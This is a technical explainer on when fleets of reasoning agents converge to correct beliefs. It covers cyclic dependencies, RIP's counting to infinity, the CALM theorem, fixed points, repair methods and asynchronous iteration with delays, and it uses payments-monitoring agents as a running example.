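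Height overstates how long this takes, because an agent works through its own rules without waiting for anyone and only messages between agents take time. A round is a period in which every agent sends everything that others need from it at least once. A claim is right after at most as many rounds as there are handovers between agents on its longest chain. In the example, the warning to customers has height 4 but needs at most two rounds. A chain of ten agents would need up to nine. The model puts no limit on how long a round lasts, so this count gives no deadline.

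Full stabilisation follows easily when the I/O graph is finite. One of its claims is the last to become right. After that, no agent's inputs change, its observations are already fixed, and so its conclusions are fixed too. (Dung and colleagues write that such a system is obviously bounded as well. That isn't quite true, since an agent could have infinitely many rules for a claim it keeps to itself, but the result holds without it.)

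None of the conditions restricts the agents' initial inputs, so the results hold whatever false claims the agents start with. This makes the model a form of self-stabilisation. The fleet's state after each change in the environment also counts as a new starting point.

### A claim that never becomes right

Dung and colleagues give an example of what can happen without boundedness. It uses letters, but it is easier to follow with numbered tickets. Agent 2 issues tickets and Agent 1 acknowledges them, under four rules:

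- Agent 2: ticket 0 is issued.
- Agent 2: if ticket n is acknowledged, ticket n + 1 is issued.
- Agent 1: if ticket n is issued, ticket n is acknowledged.
- Agent 1: if some ticket is not issued, then q.

The superagent has all four rules and needs no messages. By its rules, every ticket is issued, so q is false. Agent 1 learns of one more ticket with each exchange. After five exchanges it has tickets 0 to 4 but not ticket 5, so it concludes q. After a million exchanges it still concludes q, because the next ticket is missing.

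Every claim about a particular ticket eventually becomes right and stays right, but q is wrong at every moment of every run. This happens even though no fact changes and both agents apply their rules correctly. The cause is that q has infinitely many rules, one per ticket, and the paths below it get longer without limit. Because q has no finite height, the induction does not cover it.

A deployed fleet has a finite number of tickets, which restores the guarantee but may not help much. With exactly a million tickets, Agent 1 would drop q only when the millionth message from Agent 2 arrived. Conclusions drawn from the absence of a report, such as "a task is still unclaimed" or "nobody has reported a problem", can be wrong until the slowest relevant report arrives.

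### Routers that count to infinity

The other failure occurs in a system that is both IO-acyclic and bounded. Dung and colleagues modelled the system on the Routing Information Protocol (RIP), which internet routers have used to find short paths. For each destination, a router picks the neighbour that reports the smallest distance and adds 1 to that distance to get its own.

The network has five routers and six links: 1–2, 1–4, 2–3, 2–5, 3–5 and 4–5. At the start, all the links work, but no router has received anything. The table shows how the distances to router 5 change.

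| Step | Event | Router 1's distance to router 5 | Router 4's distance to router 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Router 5 informs router 2 | None | None |
| 2 | Router 5 informs router 4 | None | 1 |
| 3 | Router 2 informs router 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Link 1–2 fails | None | 1 |
| 5 | Router 4 informs router 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Link 4–5 fails | 2 | None |
| 7 | Router 1 informs router 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | Router 4 informs router 1 | 4 | 3 |

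After step 6, routers 1 and 4 are linked only to each other, and neither can reach router 5. Router 4 detects that its direct link to router 5 has gone, but router 1 still has a distance of 2, which it calculated from router 4's old route. When router 4 receives that 2, it treats it as the length of another route. The message contains only the distance, so router 4 cannot detect that the supposed route runs through router 4 itself. The distances then rise to 5, 6, 7 and so on without end, which networking engineers call *counting to infinity*.

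The environment has settled, both routers are honest, and they keep communicating. No claim depends on itself, because a claim that the distance is 4 rests only on claims about shorter distances, so every path of arrows ends. The system is therefore weakly stabilising, which is consistent with the run in the table. Router 1 holds "the distance is 4" for a while, then drops it for good, and the same goes for 6, 8 and every other number. Each claim settles correctly, since no distance holds, but router 1 has a wrong distance at every moment. Weak stabilisation therefore allows an agent to be wrong forever, as long as it isn't wrong about any single claim forever.

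Agents that make plans could fall into the same pattern. For example, one agent might expect to finish an hour after a second agent, which expects to finish an hour after the first. Each new estimate pushes back the other, and no finish time is correct.

Dung and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot, in general, get correct information about its environment if it has to rely on others to report changes it can't sense. Their example shows only that honest communication isn't enough to guarantee correct information in every system. Their result about finite graphs describes systems where it is enough.

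Dung and colleagues also conclude that RIP is not stabilising. This is true of their version, which sets no upper limit on distances, but deployed RIP has a limit. Charles Hedrick's 1988 specification of the protocol treats a distance of 16 as infinity, meaning the destination is unreachable. With only the distances 0 to 15, five routers can make at most 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 different distance claims. The I/O graph is then finite, and the system is stabilising by their theorem.

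In the example, the first message after the second link fails gives router 4 a distance of 3. If the two routers keep taking turns, the thirteenth message gives router 4 a distance of 15. The fourteenth makes router 1 drop the route, and the fifteenth does the same for router 4. Without the cap, the error would never end. RIP routers send their distances every 30 seconds, so the false route would last for nearly four minutes, or less if the routers also send extra updates when a route changes.

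Because of the cap, RIP treats a router 20 links away as unreachable even though a path to it exists. The superagent applies the same capped rules and reaches the same conclusion, so the routers' conclusion is correct by the model's standard. A higher cap would allow larger networks but would let false routes survive for longer.

RIP routers can also use split horizon, which means not advertising a route to the neighbour they learned it from. This would have prevented the loop in the example, because router 1 would not have advertised to router 4 the route it had learned from router 4. But according to Hedrick's specification, three routers can still pass false routes to one another in a circle.

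Dung and colleagues report that a more complex protocol, Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), was gradually replacing RIP. In OSPF, routers pass on which links work, and each router calculates all the paths for itself. The routers therefore exchange observations but not the claims they derive from them. Environment facts do not depend on anything else, so an I/O graph made up only of such facts has no arrows. It is therefore IO-acyclic, and it is finite if the number of facts is finite. A fleet that exchanged only observations would then be stabilising, provided that each agent's own rules were acyclic and each observation came directly from an agent that could sense it. OSPF routers do relay observations for one another, but they number them so that they can recognise old copies. The drawback of exchanging only observations is that every agent has to receive far more information and do all the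 reasoning itself.

### What the model assumes

The guarantees rest on several assumptions besides the conditions on dependencies. Each one does some work in the proof.

- *Agents are honest and follow fixed rules.* A message contains exactly those of the sender's current conclusions that the receiver needs. If one agent always misreported a claim, its receivers would stay wrong about that claim and possibly about everything that rests on it.
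- *Messages arrive instantly.* Once a sender is right, every message that arrives from it is right too. With delays, an old message could arrive after the sender had corrected itself. Dung and colleagues expect that their results would extend to delays and transmission errors, but they don't prove it.
- *Agents sense changes instantly and accurately.* An agent that reads a probe every five minutes doesn't meet this assumption. If the environment has settled, however, a slow but accurate reading only postpones the moment when the observation becomes right.
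- *Agents that derive the same claim use the same rules for it.* Suppose Agent 2 judged the database by its probe, while another agent judged it by how slowly it responded. If the probe reported no fault but the responses were slow, Agent 1 would receive "healthy" from one and "unhealthy" from the other, and would change its mind with every message, forever.
- *Actions don't affect the environment.* The agents in the model only collect information. A real agent that concludes that a database is unhealthy may restart it, which changes the facts that the other agents are trying to establish. Dung and colleagues were working on an extension to cover this.
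- *Agents send information without being asked.* Dung and colleagues leave open how their results would carry over to agents that request information when they need it.

The sufficient conditions for convergence require fair communication but not bounded delay, so they do not guarantee that the agents converge by a deadline. They also allow non-monotone rules, under which an agent may withdraw a conclusion when more facts arrive. The routing rules are an example, since a router drops a distance as soon as it learns of a shorter path.

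## Monotone rules and withdrawn observations

With a monotone rule, receiving more facts never makes an agent take back a conclusion. All four rules in the payments example are monotone, since none contains "not", yet the two agents kept believing there was a fault after the database had recovered. Monotone rules provide a strong guarantee for facts that arrive late, but it does not cover facts that stop being true.

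### Facts in any order

Suppose a new agent handles customers and starts with no information. Other agents send it three reports: the probe has reported a fault, payments run through this database, and customer 12 is waiting for a refund. The agent keeps every report and has three rules:

- If the probe has reported a fault, the database is unhealthy.
- If the database is unhealthy and payments run through it, payments are failing.
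- If payments are failing and a customer is waiting for a refund, that customer should get a warning.

The table compares one order of arrival with its reverse.

| Message | One order | New conclusions | Reverse order | New conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probe fault | The database is unhealthy | Customer 12 is waiting | None |
| 2 | Payments run through the database | Payments are failing | Payments run through the database | None |
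| 3 | Customer 12 is waiting | Warn customer 12 | Probe fault | All three |

The other four orders lead to the same conclusions. To see why, write F(X) for everything the agent can conclude from a set of reports X, including the reports themselves. Monotone rules guarantee that

if X ⊆ Y, then F(X) ⊆ F(Y).

The agent therefore keeps every conclusion it drew from two reports when it receives the third. It never has to retract a conclusion, and its final conclusions depend only on which reports it has received.

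Agents that also merge their records with each other must meet some further conditions. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) proves exactly when copies of a record that have received the same inputs must agree. Receiving an input must have the same effect as merging with a fresh copy that holds only that input, and the order, grouping and repetition of merges must not affect the result. Pooling reports into a set meets these conditions, but adding them up in a counter doesn't, because two agents that keep merging their totals will count the same report more than once.

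*A Rule-based Language for Web Data Management* (Abiteboul, Bienvenu and colleagues, 2011) introduces Webdamlog, a language in which networked machines called peers exchange both facts and rules. In a *positive* Webdamlog system, no rule contains "not" and peers never discard their base facts. The paper proves that every run of such a system converges to the same state. With finitely many peers, that state contains what one central database, much like the superagent, would derive from all their facts and rules. If people add facts and rules during a run, the system converges to the same state as if those additions had been there from the start. The rules may even be circular, provided that the system starts without derived claims and nobody withdraws anything.

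Keeping the facts is essential. Abiteboul and colleagues give an example in which a peer needs two messages to draw a conclusion but discards each message after processing it. The peer draws the conclusion if both messages are waiting when it runs, but never does if they always arrive in separate runs. An agent that saves nothing between sessions could fail in the same way.

### The CALM theorem

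According to the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity"), a problem has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotone (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019, *Keeping CALM*). An implementation is *consistent* if its outcome doesn't depend on the order or timing of messages. *Coordination* means messages that a machine needs even when it already has all the data, typically to make sure that nothing else is on its way.

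Two examples from the same article show the difference. In a deadlock, several database transactions wait for one another in a circle, so none can proceed. A machine with information about only some of the waits can announce a deadlock as soon as it finds a circle, because more information can only reveal more circles. Garbage collection frees memory that a program can no longer reach. A machine that has found no path to an object can't safely free it until it has checked with all the other machines, because a path might run through them.

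Joseph Hellerstein conjectured the theorem in a 2010 keynote at PODS, a conference on database theory. Tom Ameloot, Frank Neven and Jan Van den Bussche proved it for networks of machines that run database queries, in papers from 2011 and 2013.

The "only if" half depends on what information the machines have. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) showed that some non-monotone queries need no coordination if machines can infer on their own that certain facts are absent. For example, if every agent knows that Agent 2 holds every fact about the database, Agent 2 can rule out a recorded fault without asking the others. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) reports that the "only if" half also fails when machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast their messages. A likely reason is that when a round ends, each machine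 can infer that no message from that round is still missing.

Later versions of the theorem cover more than database queries. Li and Lee proved it for replicated objects in general, defining a problem as a function from sets of inputs to outputs. The outputs are ordered, and a higher output includes or refines a lower one. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, extended the theorem to any function between ordered domains, and then to tasks with several acceptable answers. For those tasks, any acceptable answers given so far must have a common extension that is still acceptable, however the input grows.

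In Hellerstein's example, three voters each choose between two candidates. After two ballots for different candidates, the result is "no winner". If this means "no winner yet", the task is monotone, because a later winner adds to the announcement without contradicting it. If every announcement must be final, an official must close the polls and shut out the third voter before announcing "no winner". Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable choice a *commitment*, which locks and voting protocols can enforce. "No fault found" can likewise mean "none yet" or be a final result, and agents should probably state which they mean.

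Hellerstein also points out that consistency guarantees only that a common state exists. The system reaches that state only if messages arrive, so fair communication is still necessary.

All these results concern inputs that only grow. When a probe changes from "fault" to "no fault", the new reading replaces the old one, so the current reading isn't a growing input. A log of dated readings grows, but whether the database is unhealthy *now* depends on the latest entry. The payments agents use monotone rules to decide this, but the task isn't monotone because one new entry can reverse the answer.

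### A belief that outlives its cause

The table shows the payments agents running from a fresh start. Dung and colleagues used this two-agent run to show that their convergence theorem needs acyclic dependencies.

| Event | Agent 1: are payments failing? | Agent 2: is the database unhealthy? | Agent 2's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with the probe reporting a fault | No | Yes | Probe |
| Agent 2 informs Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Probe |
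| Agent 1 informs Agent 2 | Yes | Yes | Probe, failing payments |
| The probe recovers | Yes | Yes | Failing payments |
| Agent 1 informs Agent 2 | Yes | Yes | Failing payments |
| Agent 2 informs Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Failing payments |

Further messages change nothing, because each one replaces the last but repeats the same claim. Dung and colleagues compare the result with the superagent's. After the recovery, the superagent has only two facts: payments run through the database, and the payments service has connections open. It concludes nothing about a fault from these.

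The order of messages now matters as well. Suppose the probe recovers just before Agent 1's first message reaches Agent 2. If Agent 2 sends the next message, Agent 1 learns that the database is fine and the error disappears. If Agent 1's message arrives first, the error becomes permanent.

Abiteboul and colleagues found the same problem in positive Webdamlog systems. In their example, one peer derives a claim from a base fact and passes the claim to another peer, which passes it back. If someone deletes the base fact after the system has converged, both peers keep the claim, even though neither would ever have held it if the fact had been deleted before the run started.

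Another of their examples shows that a rule with "not" can cause this without any deletion. In a payments version of the example, Agent 1 might assume that an outage is unplanned unless it has received a maintenance notice. Agent 2 has the notice and also repeats back to Agent 1 whatever Agent 1 reports about the outage. If Agent 2 sends the notice before Agent 1 has drawn any conclusion, Agent 1 does not assume that the outage is unplanned. If Agent 1 reports that the outage is unplanned before the notice arrives, it receives the same claim back as a report from Agent 2, and both agents still hold the claim after the notice arrives.

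### Two fixed points

The payments rules are short enough to write as equations:

- a = b and c
- b = (a and d) or e

Here a means that payments are failing, and b means that the database is unhealthy. The observations are c (payments run through the database), d (the payments service has connections open) and e (the probe reports a fault). A *fixed point* is a set of beliefs that the agents' rules and messages leave unchanged, that is, a solution to both equations.

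While the probe reports a fault, e is true, so b must be true and therefore a must be too, which leaves only one solution. After the probe recovers, c and d are true and e is false, so the equations reduce to a = b and b = a. These have two solutions, one with a and b both false and one with both true. The agents were already at the second solution when the probe recovered, and they stay there because it still satisfies both equations.

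The superagent settles on the first solution, because its stable model contains only what follows from the facts. For rules without "not", the stable model is the *least fixed point*. *Putting Logic-Based Distributed Systems on Stable Grounds* (Ameloot, Van den Bussche and colleagues, 2016) builds it by starting with the facts and adding whatever the rules yield until nothing new appears. The payments rules yield nothing from c and d alone, so a and b are false.

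An agent fleet can start anywhere, though. Let F(X) now stand for the fleet's beliefs after one full round of messages and reasoning, if its beliefs before the round were X and the observations no longer change. The starting beliefs S lie somewhere between no beliefs at all (∅) and every possible belief (U). Monotone rules preserve that order, so after n rounds

Fⁿ(∅) ⊆ Fⁿ(S) ⊆ Fⁿ(U).

If there are finitely many claims, the left side grows until it reaches the least fixed point. The right side shrinks until it reaches the greatest fixed point, the largest set of beliefs that can sustain itself. The fleet therefore ends up between the two. (Agents needn't work in rounds for this to hold, as long as communication is fair and messages replace old inputs.)

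The fleet therefore recovers every correct claim, however bad its starting state, and the only errors that can remain are surplus claims. In the payments example, these are false alarms. If the agents instead exchanged claims that things were working, using rules of the same shape, the remaining errors would be false reassurances, which seems worse.

It also follows that, for any observations, a finite system of monotone rules reaches the correct picture from every start exactly when it has a single fixed point. If it has two, a fleet that starts at the wrong one stays there. The payments agents lack even weak stabilisation, because no order of messages leads them out of the false belief. Even if the probe had never reported a fault, so that there was no observation to withdraw, a garbled message to Agent 2 that payments were failing could establish the false belief.

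If the dependencies are acyclic, there is only one fixed point, because the observations determine every claim level by level. The circular payments rules also have only one fixed point while payments use a backup database, because c is then false, which makes a false and b equal to e. If the switch lasts long enough for Agent 1 to inform Agent 2 and then for Agent 2 to inform Agent 1, the false belief disappears and does not return after payments switch back.

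All this assumes that agents recompute their conclusions and replace old inputs. The step-by-step construction of the least fixed point only adds claims, so an agent that works this way never drops a false claim, even if its rules are acyclic. A language-model agent whose context only grows may behave similarly, unless it treats later text as a replacement for earlier text.

### Repairs and what they cost

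The simplest repair is to remove the circle. In the payments example, dropping Agent 2's rule for reasoning back from the symptom loses no correct conclusions, because Agent 1 learns about failing payments only from Agent 2. The rule would be useful if Agent 1 had its own evidence, such as a count of failed payments. Agent 1 could then send "my own count shows that payments are failing" as a separate claim, and Agent 2 could reason back from that claim alone. However, someone has to notice the circle, and the agents have to distinguish this claim from the plain claim that payments are failing.

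Abiteboul and colleagues offer a more systematic version. In a *strongly stratified* Webdamlog system, the designer assigns every kind of claim a level, and all claims on the same level belong to the same peer. A rule may use claims from its own level or below, but any claim it negates must come from a lower level. Claims can therefore depend on each other in a circle only within one peer, where this is harmless because the peer recomputes its conclusions from scratch each time. With finitely many peers, such a system converges even when people delete facts and rules, and its final state is correct for those that remain.

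No peer has access to the whole set of rules, and none has to inspect it, because each peer refuses to apply any rule that breaks the levels. But the result covers only peers that pass on finished conclusions, not partly evaluated rules, and under the levels, two agents cannot reason back and forth about the same claims. In the payments example, one agent would have to receive all three observations and apply both rules itself.

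If the circular dependencies have to stay, agents can attach provenance to each claim, recording what it rests on. "The database is unhealthy" rests on {e}, and "Payments are failing" rests on {c, e}. Agent 2's other reason for thinking the database unhealthy rests on {c, d, e}. Every set contains e, so the agents drop all these claims once they learn that e no longer holds. If another probe still reported a fault, they would keep the claims, because they would have a reason that doesn't depend on e.

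The records can become very large. A claim that needs 20 conditions, each supported by two independent observations, has more than a million minimal sets of supporting observations. Recording these sets also doesn't protect the agents if the record itself is wrong. Suppose a fault leaves Agent 2 with the input "payments are failing, because payments run through this database". Payments do run through this database, so the claim that they are failing appears to have current support. Agent 2 then concludes, based on {c, d}, that the database is unhealthy and tells Agent 1. The two agents again sustain each other's error indefinitely.

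A step count solves this problem. Each observation has a count of 0, and each derived claim has a count one higher than the highest count among its conditions. If an agent can derive a claim in several ways, it keeps the lowest count. Agents discard any claim whose count exceeds the number of different derived claims in the fleet, because non-circular reasoning never needs more steps than that.

The payments example has three derived claims: the database is unhealthy (count 1), payments are failing (2) and refunds should wait (3). When the probe recovers, Agent 2's only remaining reason to call the database unhealthy is "payments are failing", which has a count of 2, so the count for "the database is unhealthy" rises to 3. Agent 2 sends this count to Agent 1, where "payments are failing" would then have a count of 4, so Agent 1 discards that claim. Agent 1's reply removes Agent 2's last reason,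 and one more message from Agent 2 clears Agent 1's input.

This works from any corrupted start because "unhealthy at count 1" and "unhealthy at count 3" are different claims, so the dependencies are acyclic and finite, as Dung and colleagues' stabilisation theorem requires. It is the same idea as RIP's cap on distances and has the same drawback. With a thousand derived claims, a false belief might circulate for a thousand steps before it disappears.

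Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, store every step of reasoning as a justification and accept a claim only if some chain of justifications leads back to the observations. A single agent can check this by itself, but across agents the check has the same structure as distributed garbage collection. The observations are the starting points from which every accepted claim must be reachable, and two claims that support only each other are like two objects that point only to each other. Agent 2 can't detect such a loop locally, because its justification from Agent 1 looks valid. To drop the claim safely, it has to establish that no agent can supply another reason for it, which is a non-monotone question and requires coordination.

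Database systems often avoid storing every justification. When an observation is withdrawn, they delete every claim that might depend on it, then re-derive whatever still follows from the rest. Abiteboul and colleagues mention methods of this general kind, called view maintenance, as a way to handle deletions in Webdamlog, but leave them to future work.

The payments agents would delete all three derived claims and find no reason to restore any of them. But if a second probe still reported a fault, the agents would delete three true claims and restore them a moment later, and Agent 1 might let refunds go out in between. Every agent also has to finish deleting before any agent starts to re-derive claims. Otherwise Agent 1 could send its old claim to Agent 2 and restart the circle. The fleet therefore has to wait for its slowest member, and an offline agent can block the repair.

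Agents also need a reliable way to announce withdrawals. A common method is the tombstone, a permanent mark that an item has been withdrawn. If reports are numbered, an agent that receives "report 17 is withdrawn" before report 17 itself can ignore the report when it arrives. Agents only ever add reports and tombstones, so the order in which they arrive doesn't matter. But the list of reports still in force can shrink, so acting on that list remains non-monotone. As Hellerstein and Alvaro note, tombstones take up memory, and all the machines eventually have to agree on which ones to delete.

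Giving each claim an expiry date takes less work than any of these methods, but if each message renews the date, the two payments agents will keep renewing each other's claim.

### Which agent tasks are monotone

Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, turned the CALM theorem into a test for organisational work. The answer "yes" to any of these questions marks a task as non-monotone:

- Do the subtasks draw on a shared, limited resource?
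- Does someone have to make sure that something is absent?
- Can one agent's output make another agent's earlier output wrong?
- Does correctness depend on the specific content of another agent's output?

If every answer is "no", the task counts as monotone provided that the outputs can always be combined validly.

Ju classified 48 of 65 common business workflows (74%) as monotone, including 9 that only need their steps to happen in the right order. The other 17 all involve dividing a limited resource, such as a budget, staff or stock. A language model then classified 42% of 13,417 tasks from a US database of occupations as monotone, with shares ranging from 52% in the sciences to 32% in management.

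These figures depend on how one divides a task into parts. When Ju reclassified ten of the workflows under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category. The language model agreed closely with Ju's labels on the 65 workflows, but nobody proved those labels right.

Ju also ran ten tasks with agents built on GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Without coordination, the agents produced valid results in 90 to 100% of runs on the four fully monotone tasks and in none on the four non-monotone tasks, such as dividing a budget. The failures are not very surprising, because agents that can't see each other's requests have no dependable way to keep the total within a budget. A better model would have the same problem. The comparison of token use is more useful. Coordinated runs used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens (the units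 of text a model processes), which is a good reason not to coordinate everything.

Ju's test shows whether agents can work separately while information accumulates, but not whether they can recover from information that was wrong. Five agents can analyse five regional markets without coordination, but if one later retracts a figure, every agent that used it has to find out.

Collecting findings is the clearest example of a monotone task for a fleet. If a test reproduces a bug in a given version of a program, that version has the bug whatever other agents find. Other common reports can become false, but agents can often replace them with reports that stay true.

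| Report | What could make it false | A version that stays true |
|---|---|---|
| The database is unhealthy | The next reading | The probe reported a fault at 09:10 |
| There is no problem | One late finding | Checks 1 to 10 all passed at 09:10 |
| Supplier B is the best option | A better offer | Supplier B's offer scored 80, so the best score so far is at least 80 |
| The budget has room for this purchase | Another agent's purchase | This agent has €500 reserved for the purchase |

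The ten-check version relies on a fixed list. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe the same method for an online shopping cart, where the checkout message lists every earlier change to the cart. A server that receives the message waits until it has all those changes, so it doesn't have to ask other servers whether any are missing. An agent with a list of ten checks can wait for ten results, but one missing result holds up the report. Someone also has to decide that ten checks are enough, which is a commitment like closing the polls.

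Reserving the €500 also requires a commitment, since someone has to set the money aside before the agents start spending separately. Each agent can then spend its own share without asking the others, although one may run out while another has money left.

Dated reports avoid false statements but leave the reader to decide whether they still apply. A customer who asks about a refund at 09:20 wants to know whether payments work now. A true report about 09:10 answers that question only if the reader can assume that nothing relevant has changed in the ten minutes since.

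## How delay affects convergence

In a real fleet, an agent may use a reading ten minutes or ten hours after it was taken. Dung and colleagues' model leaves out this delay because its messages arrive instantly. A designer who includes delay can assume that it has a known bound, that it has an unknown bound, or that it has no bound but every update eventually arrives.

In the earlier chain, Agent 2 reads the database's probe and informs Agent 1, which informs Agent 3, which answers customers. Suppose Agent 2 reads the probe at least every five minutes, each agent sends its conclusions every minute, and messages arrive in order within two minutes. If the probe changes once and then stays the same, Agent 2 is right within 5 minutes of the change, Agent 1 within 8 and Agent 3 within 11. If these limits exist but nobody knows them, there is still a deadline that nobody can calculate. If updates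 are certain to arrive but can take any length of time, all three agents still become right, but there is no deadline.

### Asynchronous iteration

An iteration repeats a calculation and feeds each result into the next. In an *asynchronous iteration*, several agents share the calculation. Each one recalculates its own value at its own pace, using the latest copies it has of the others' values, however old they are. According to a survey by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), Chazan and Miranker introduced the idea in 1969 for solving linear equations. In symbols, agent i updates its value by

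xᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(x₁(τ₁), x₂(τ₂), …, xₙ(τₙ)),

where τⱼ is the time at which agent j held the value that agent i is now using. In the version that Daggitt and Griffin (2020), in *Dynamic asynchronous iterations*, use, the network may delay, lose, reorder or duplicate messages. The only fixed rule is that no message arrives before its sender has sent it.

"Eventually" here means that every agent keeps updating and every old copy goes out of use for good. Fair communication doesn't guarantee the second condition, because a faulty network could redeliver the same old message every day between the new ones.

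Suppose two agents estimate how long their jobs will take. Each has two hours of its own work and must check the other's work, and checking takes half as long as the other's total. Each agent therefore sets its estimate to 2 plus half the other's estimate, and the correct answer is 4 hours each. The agents start with estimates of 12 and 0.

| Step | Copy used | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
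| Start | | 12 | 0 |
| B updates | A's 12 | 12 | 8 |
| A updates | B's 0 | 2 | 8 |
| B updates | A's 12 again | 2 | 8 |
| A updates | B's 8 | 6 | 8 |
| B updates | A's 2 | 6 | 3 |
| A updates | B's 8 again | 6 | 3 |
| B updates | A's 6 | 6 | 5 |
| A updates | B's 3 | 3.5 | 5 |

Because agent A uses old copies, its estimate goes from 2, which is too low, to 6, which is too high. The largest error still falls from 8 hours to 1.

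### Why some rules converge under any delay

Both estimates start between −4 and 12, within 8 hours of the correct answer. Any update using a number in this range gives a result between 0 and 8. Once both agents have updated and all copies from before then are out of use, every further update uses a number between 0 and 8 and gives a result between 2 and 6. The next range is 3 to 5, and so on. A very old message can delay the move to the next range, but it can't push an agent back out of a range that the whole fleet and all its messages have already reached.

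Dimitri Bertsekas turned this into a general theorem in 1983. It requires a series of sets of states, each inside the one before, with three properties:

1. Each set consists of a separate range of allowed values for each agent, so any combination of values from those ranges is in the set.
2. If the agents apply their rules to any state in one set, the result is in the next set.
3. The sets close in on the correct state.

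The proof takes the sets one at a time. Suppose that from some moment on, all values and all copies in use come from set k. Each agent's next update and all its later ones then land in its range for set k + 1. Every agent keeps updating, so eventually all values are in set k + 1. Copies made before that point later go out of use, and the argument repeats from set k + 1.

The separate ranges matter because one agent may have updated ten times while another has updated once. An agent can then be using copies of values that never existed at the same time. If the set contains every combination of values from the ranges, it also contains this mixture.

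Aydin Üresin and Michel Dubois developed this approach for values that are not numbers, such as routes or sets of claims. *Asynchronous iterations in ultrametric spaces* (2017) states that a rule converges to its single fixed point under every permitted pattern of delays if and only if the sets used in this approach exist.

Two kinds of fleet from the previous sections have such nested sets. The first has finitely many claims and acyclic dependencies, and its set k can contain the states in which agents are right about every claim that needs at most k handovers. Once the environment has settled, such a fleet reaches the correct picture even if messages are slow or arrive out of order. Dung and colleagues expected their results to extend to delays, and the nested sets prove this for these fleets. The second kind is a finite system of monotone rules with a single fixed point. Its nested sets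 lie between Fᵏ(∅) and Fᵏ(U), the same limits that bounded the fleet's beliefs without delay. The payments agents have two fixed points after the probe recovers, so no such sets exist for them.

Routers that look for shortest paths qualify too, provided that every router has a path to the destination. This condition failed when routers 1 and 4 lost their last link to router 5. Even when the rule converges, delay can increase the number of messages it needs. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis report that n routers working in step need at most n³ messages, while unlucky delays can make the number grow exponentially with n. This seems to be rare in practice.

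### From eventual convergence to a deadline

The nested sets give the number of stages but not how long each one lasts. Daggitt and Griffin measure the stages in *pseudocycles*. A pseudocycle is a period in which each agent stops using information from before the period and then updates at least once. The agents make at least as much progress in one pseudocycle as in one round where they all update together with current information.

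In the example, the error falls from 8 hours to at most half an hour in four pseudocycles. If no agent uses a copy more than 20 minutes old, and each recalculates at least every 10 minutes, a pseudocycle takes at most 30 minutes, so all four take at most two hours. Without those limits, four pseudocycles are still enough, but they could take any length of time.

The deadline also applies only if the fleet's membership stays the same. Daggitt and Griffin found that several earlier papers had treated a network with changing members as a series of fixed networks, each starting from the final state of the last, which overlooks messages from members that have left. If an agent sends an estimate and then shuts down, the estimate can still arrive and prevent the remaining agents from converging. In their model, a pseudocycle counts only if the membership and the rules stay the same throughout, so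 a fleet that keeps starting and stopping helpers may never complete the four pseudocycles it needs.

### Rules that need a limit on delay

Averaging is a natural way for agents to reach agreement, but it can fail if delays keep growing. Suppose two agents hold the estimates 0 and 8. Each repeatedly replaces its own estimate with the average of that estimate and its latest copy of the other's. If they exchange estimates before every update, both reach 4 after one update. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis describe a case in which the agents exchange estimates less and less often. In the table, the agents make two updates before the next exchange, then three, then four, then five.

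| Updates since the last exchange | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5.31 | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 2.77 | 5.23 | 2.46 |

Each agent moves most of the way to the other's old position, so they almost swap places. If the gaps between exchanges keep growing like this, the difference never falls below about 2.31, even though the agents exchange estimates infinitely often. If they always made five updates between exchanges, the difference would shrink by a sixteenth each time and fall below 0.1 after 68 exchanges. Any fixed limit on the number of updates between exchanges is enough for the agents to converge, and nobody has to know the limit, but a higher one makes convergence slower.

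Averaging has no nested sets because it has many fixed points. Two agents that both hold 6 stay at 6, and two that both hold 2 stay at 2. The timing of messages can therefore determine which value they agree on, and nothing in the rule ties that value to the environment. If the agents above took turns and always used current values, they would move to 4, 6, 5, 5.5 and so on, and settle at about 5.33 instead of 4.

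Other rules converge only if the delay is short compared with the size of each agent's steps. Suppose three agents each run some servers and keep track of how far their own number is above plan. All three should be at zero. In each round, an agent subtracts from its excess

s × (1.5 × its own excess + the other two agents' excesses),

where s is the step size. If all three are 9 above plan and each applies the rule many times before hearing from the others, each ends up at −12, because 1.5 × (−12) + 9 + 9 = 0. Each agent has corrected for the whole fleet. When they next exchange numbers, all three overcorrect again, to 16 and then to about −21.3. Smaller steps don't help here, because each agent simply takes more of them before the next exchange.

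Smaller steps help the agents converge if the delay has a limit. Suppose the agents update once per round, and their copies of each other's values are always the same number of rounds old.

| Step size s | Oldest copies with which the fleet still settles at zero |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 rounds |
| 0.25 | 5 rounds |
| 0.1 | 16 rounds |

If agents update their states in small steps, an old copy of another agent's state is still roughly right, because that agent can't have moved far since the copy was made. Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1986) showed that a large class of update rules that reduce an objective function step by step still converge if the delays and the gaps between messages are not too large. The designer therefore needs at least a rough bound on these delays and gaps to choose a safe step size.

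The fleet can also avoid the problem if each agent gives its own excess a weight of 3, more than the weights of the other two together. The sequence would then be 9, −6, 4, −2.7 and so on. Nested sets would exist, and with small enough steps the fleet would converge under any delay that doesn't last for ever.

The results that rely on bounded delay also assume that each agent knows its *own* current value. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that some of these results fail without this assumption. A language-model agent can violate it by resuming work from an old summary.

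### Leader election in changing networks

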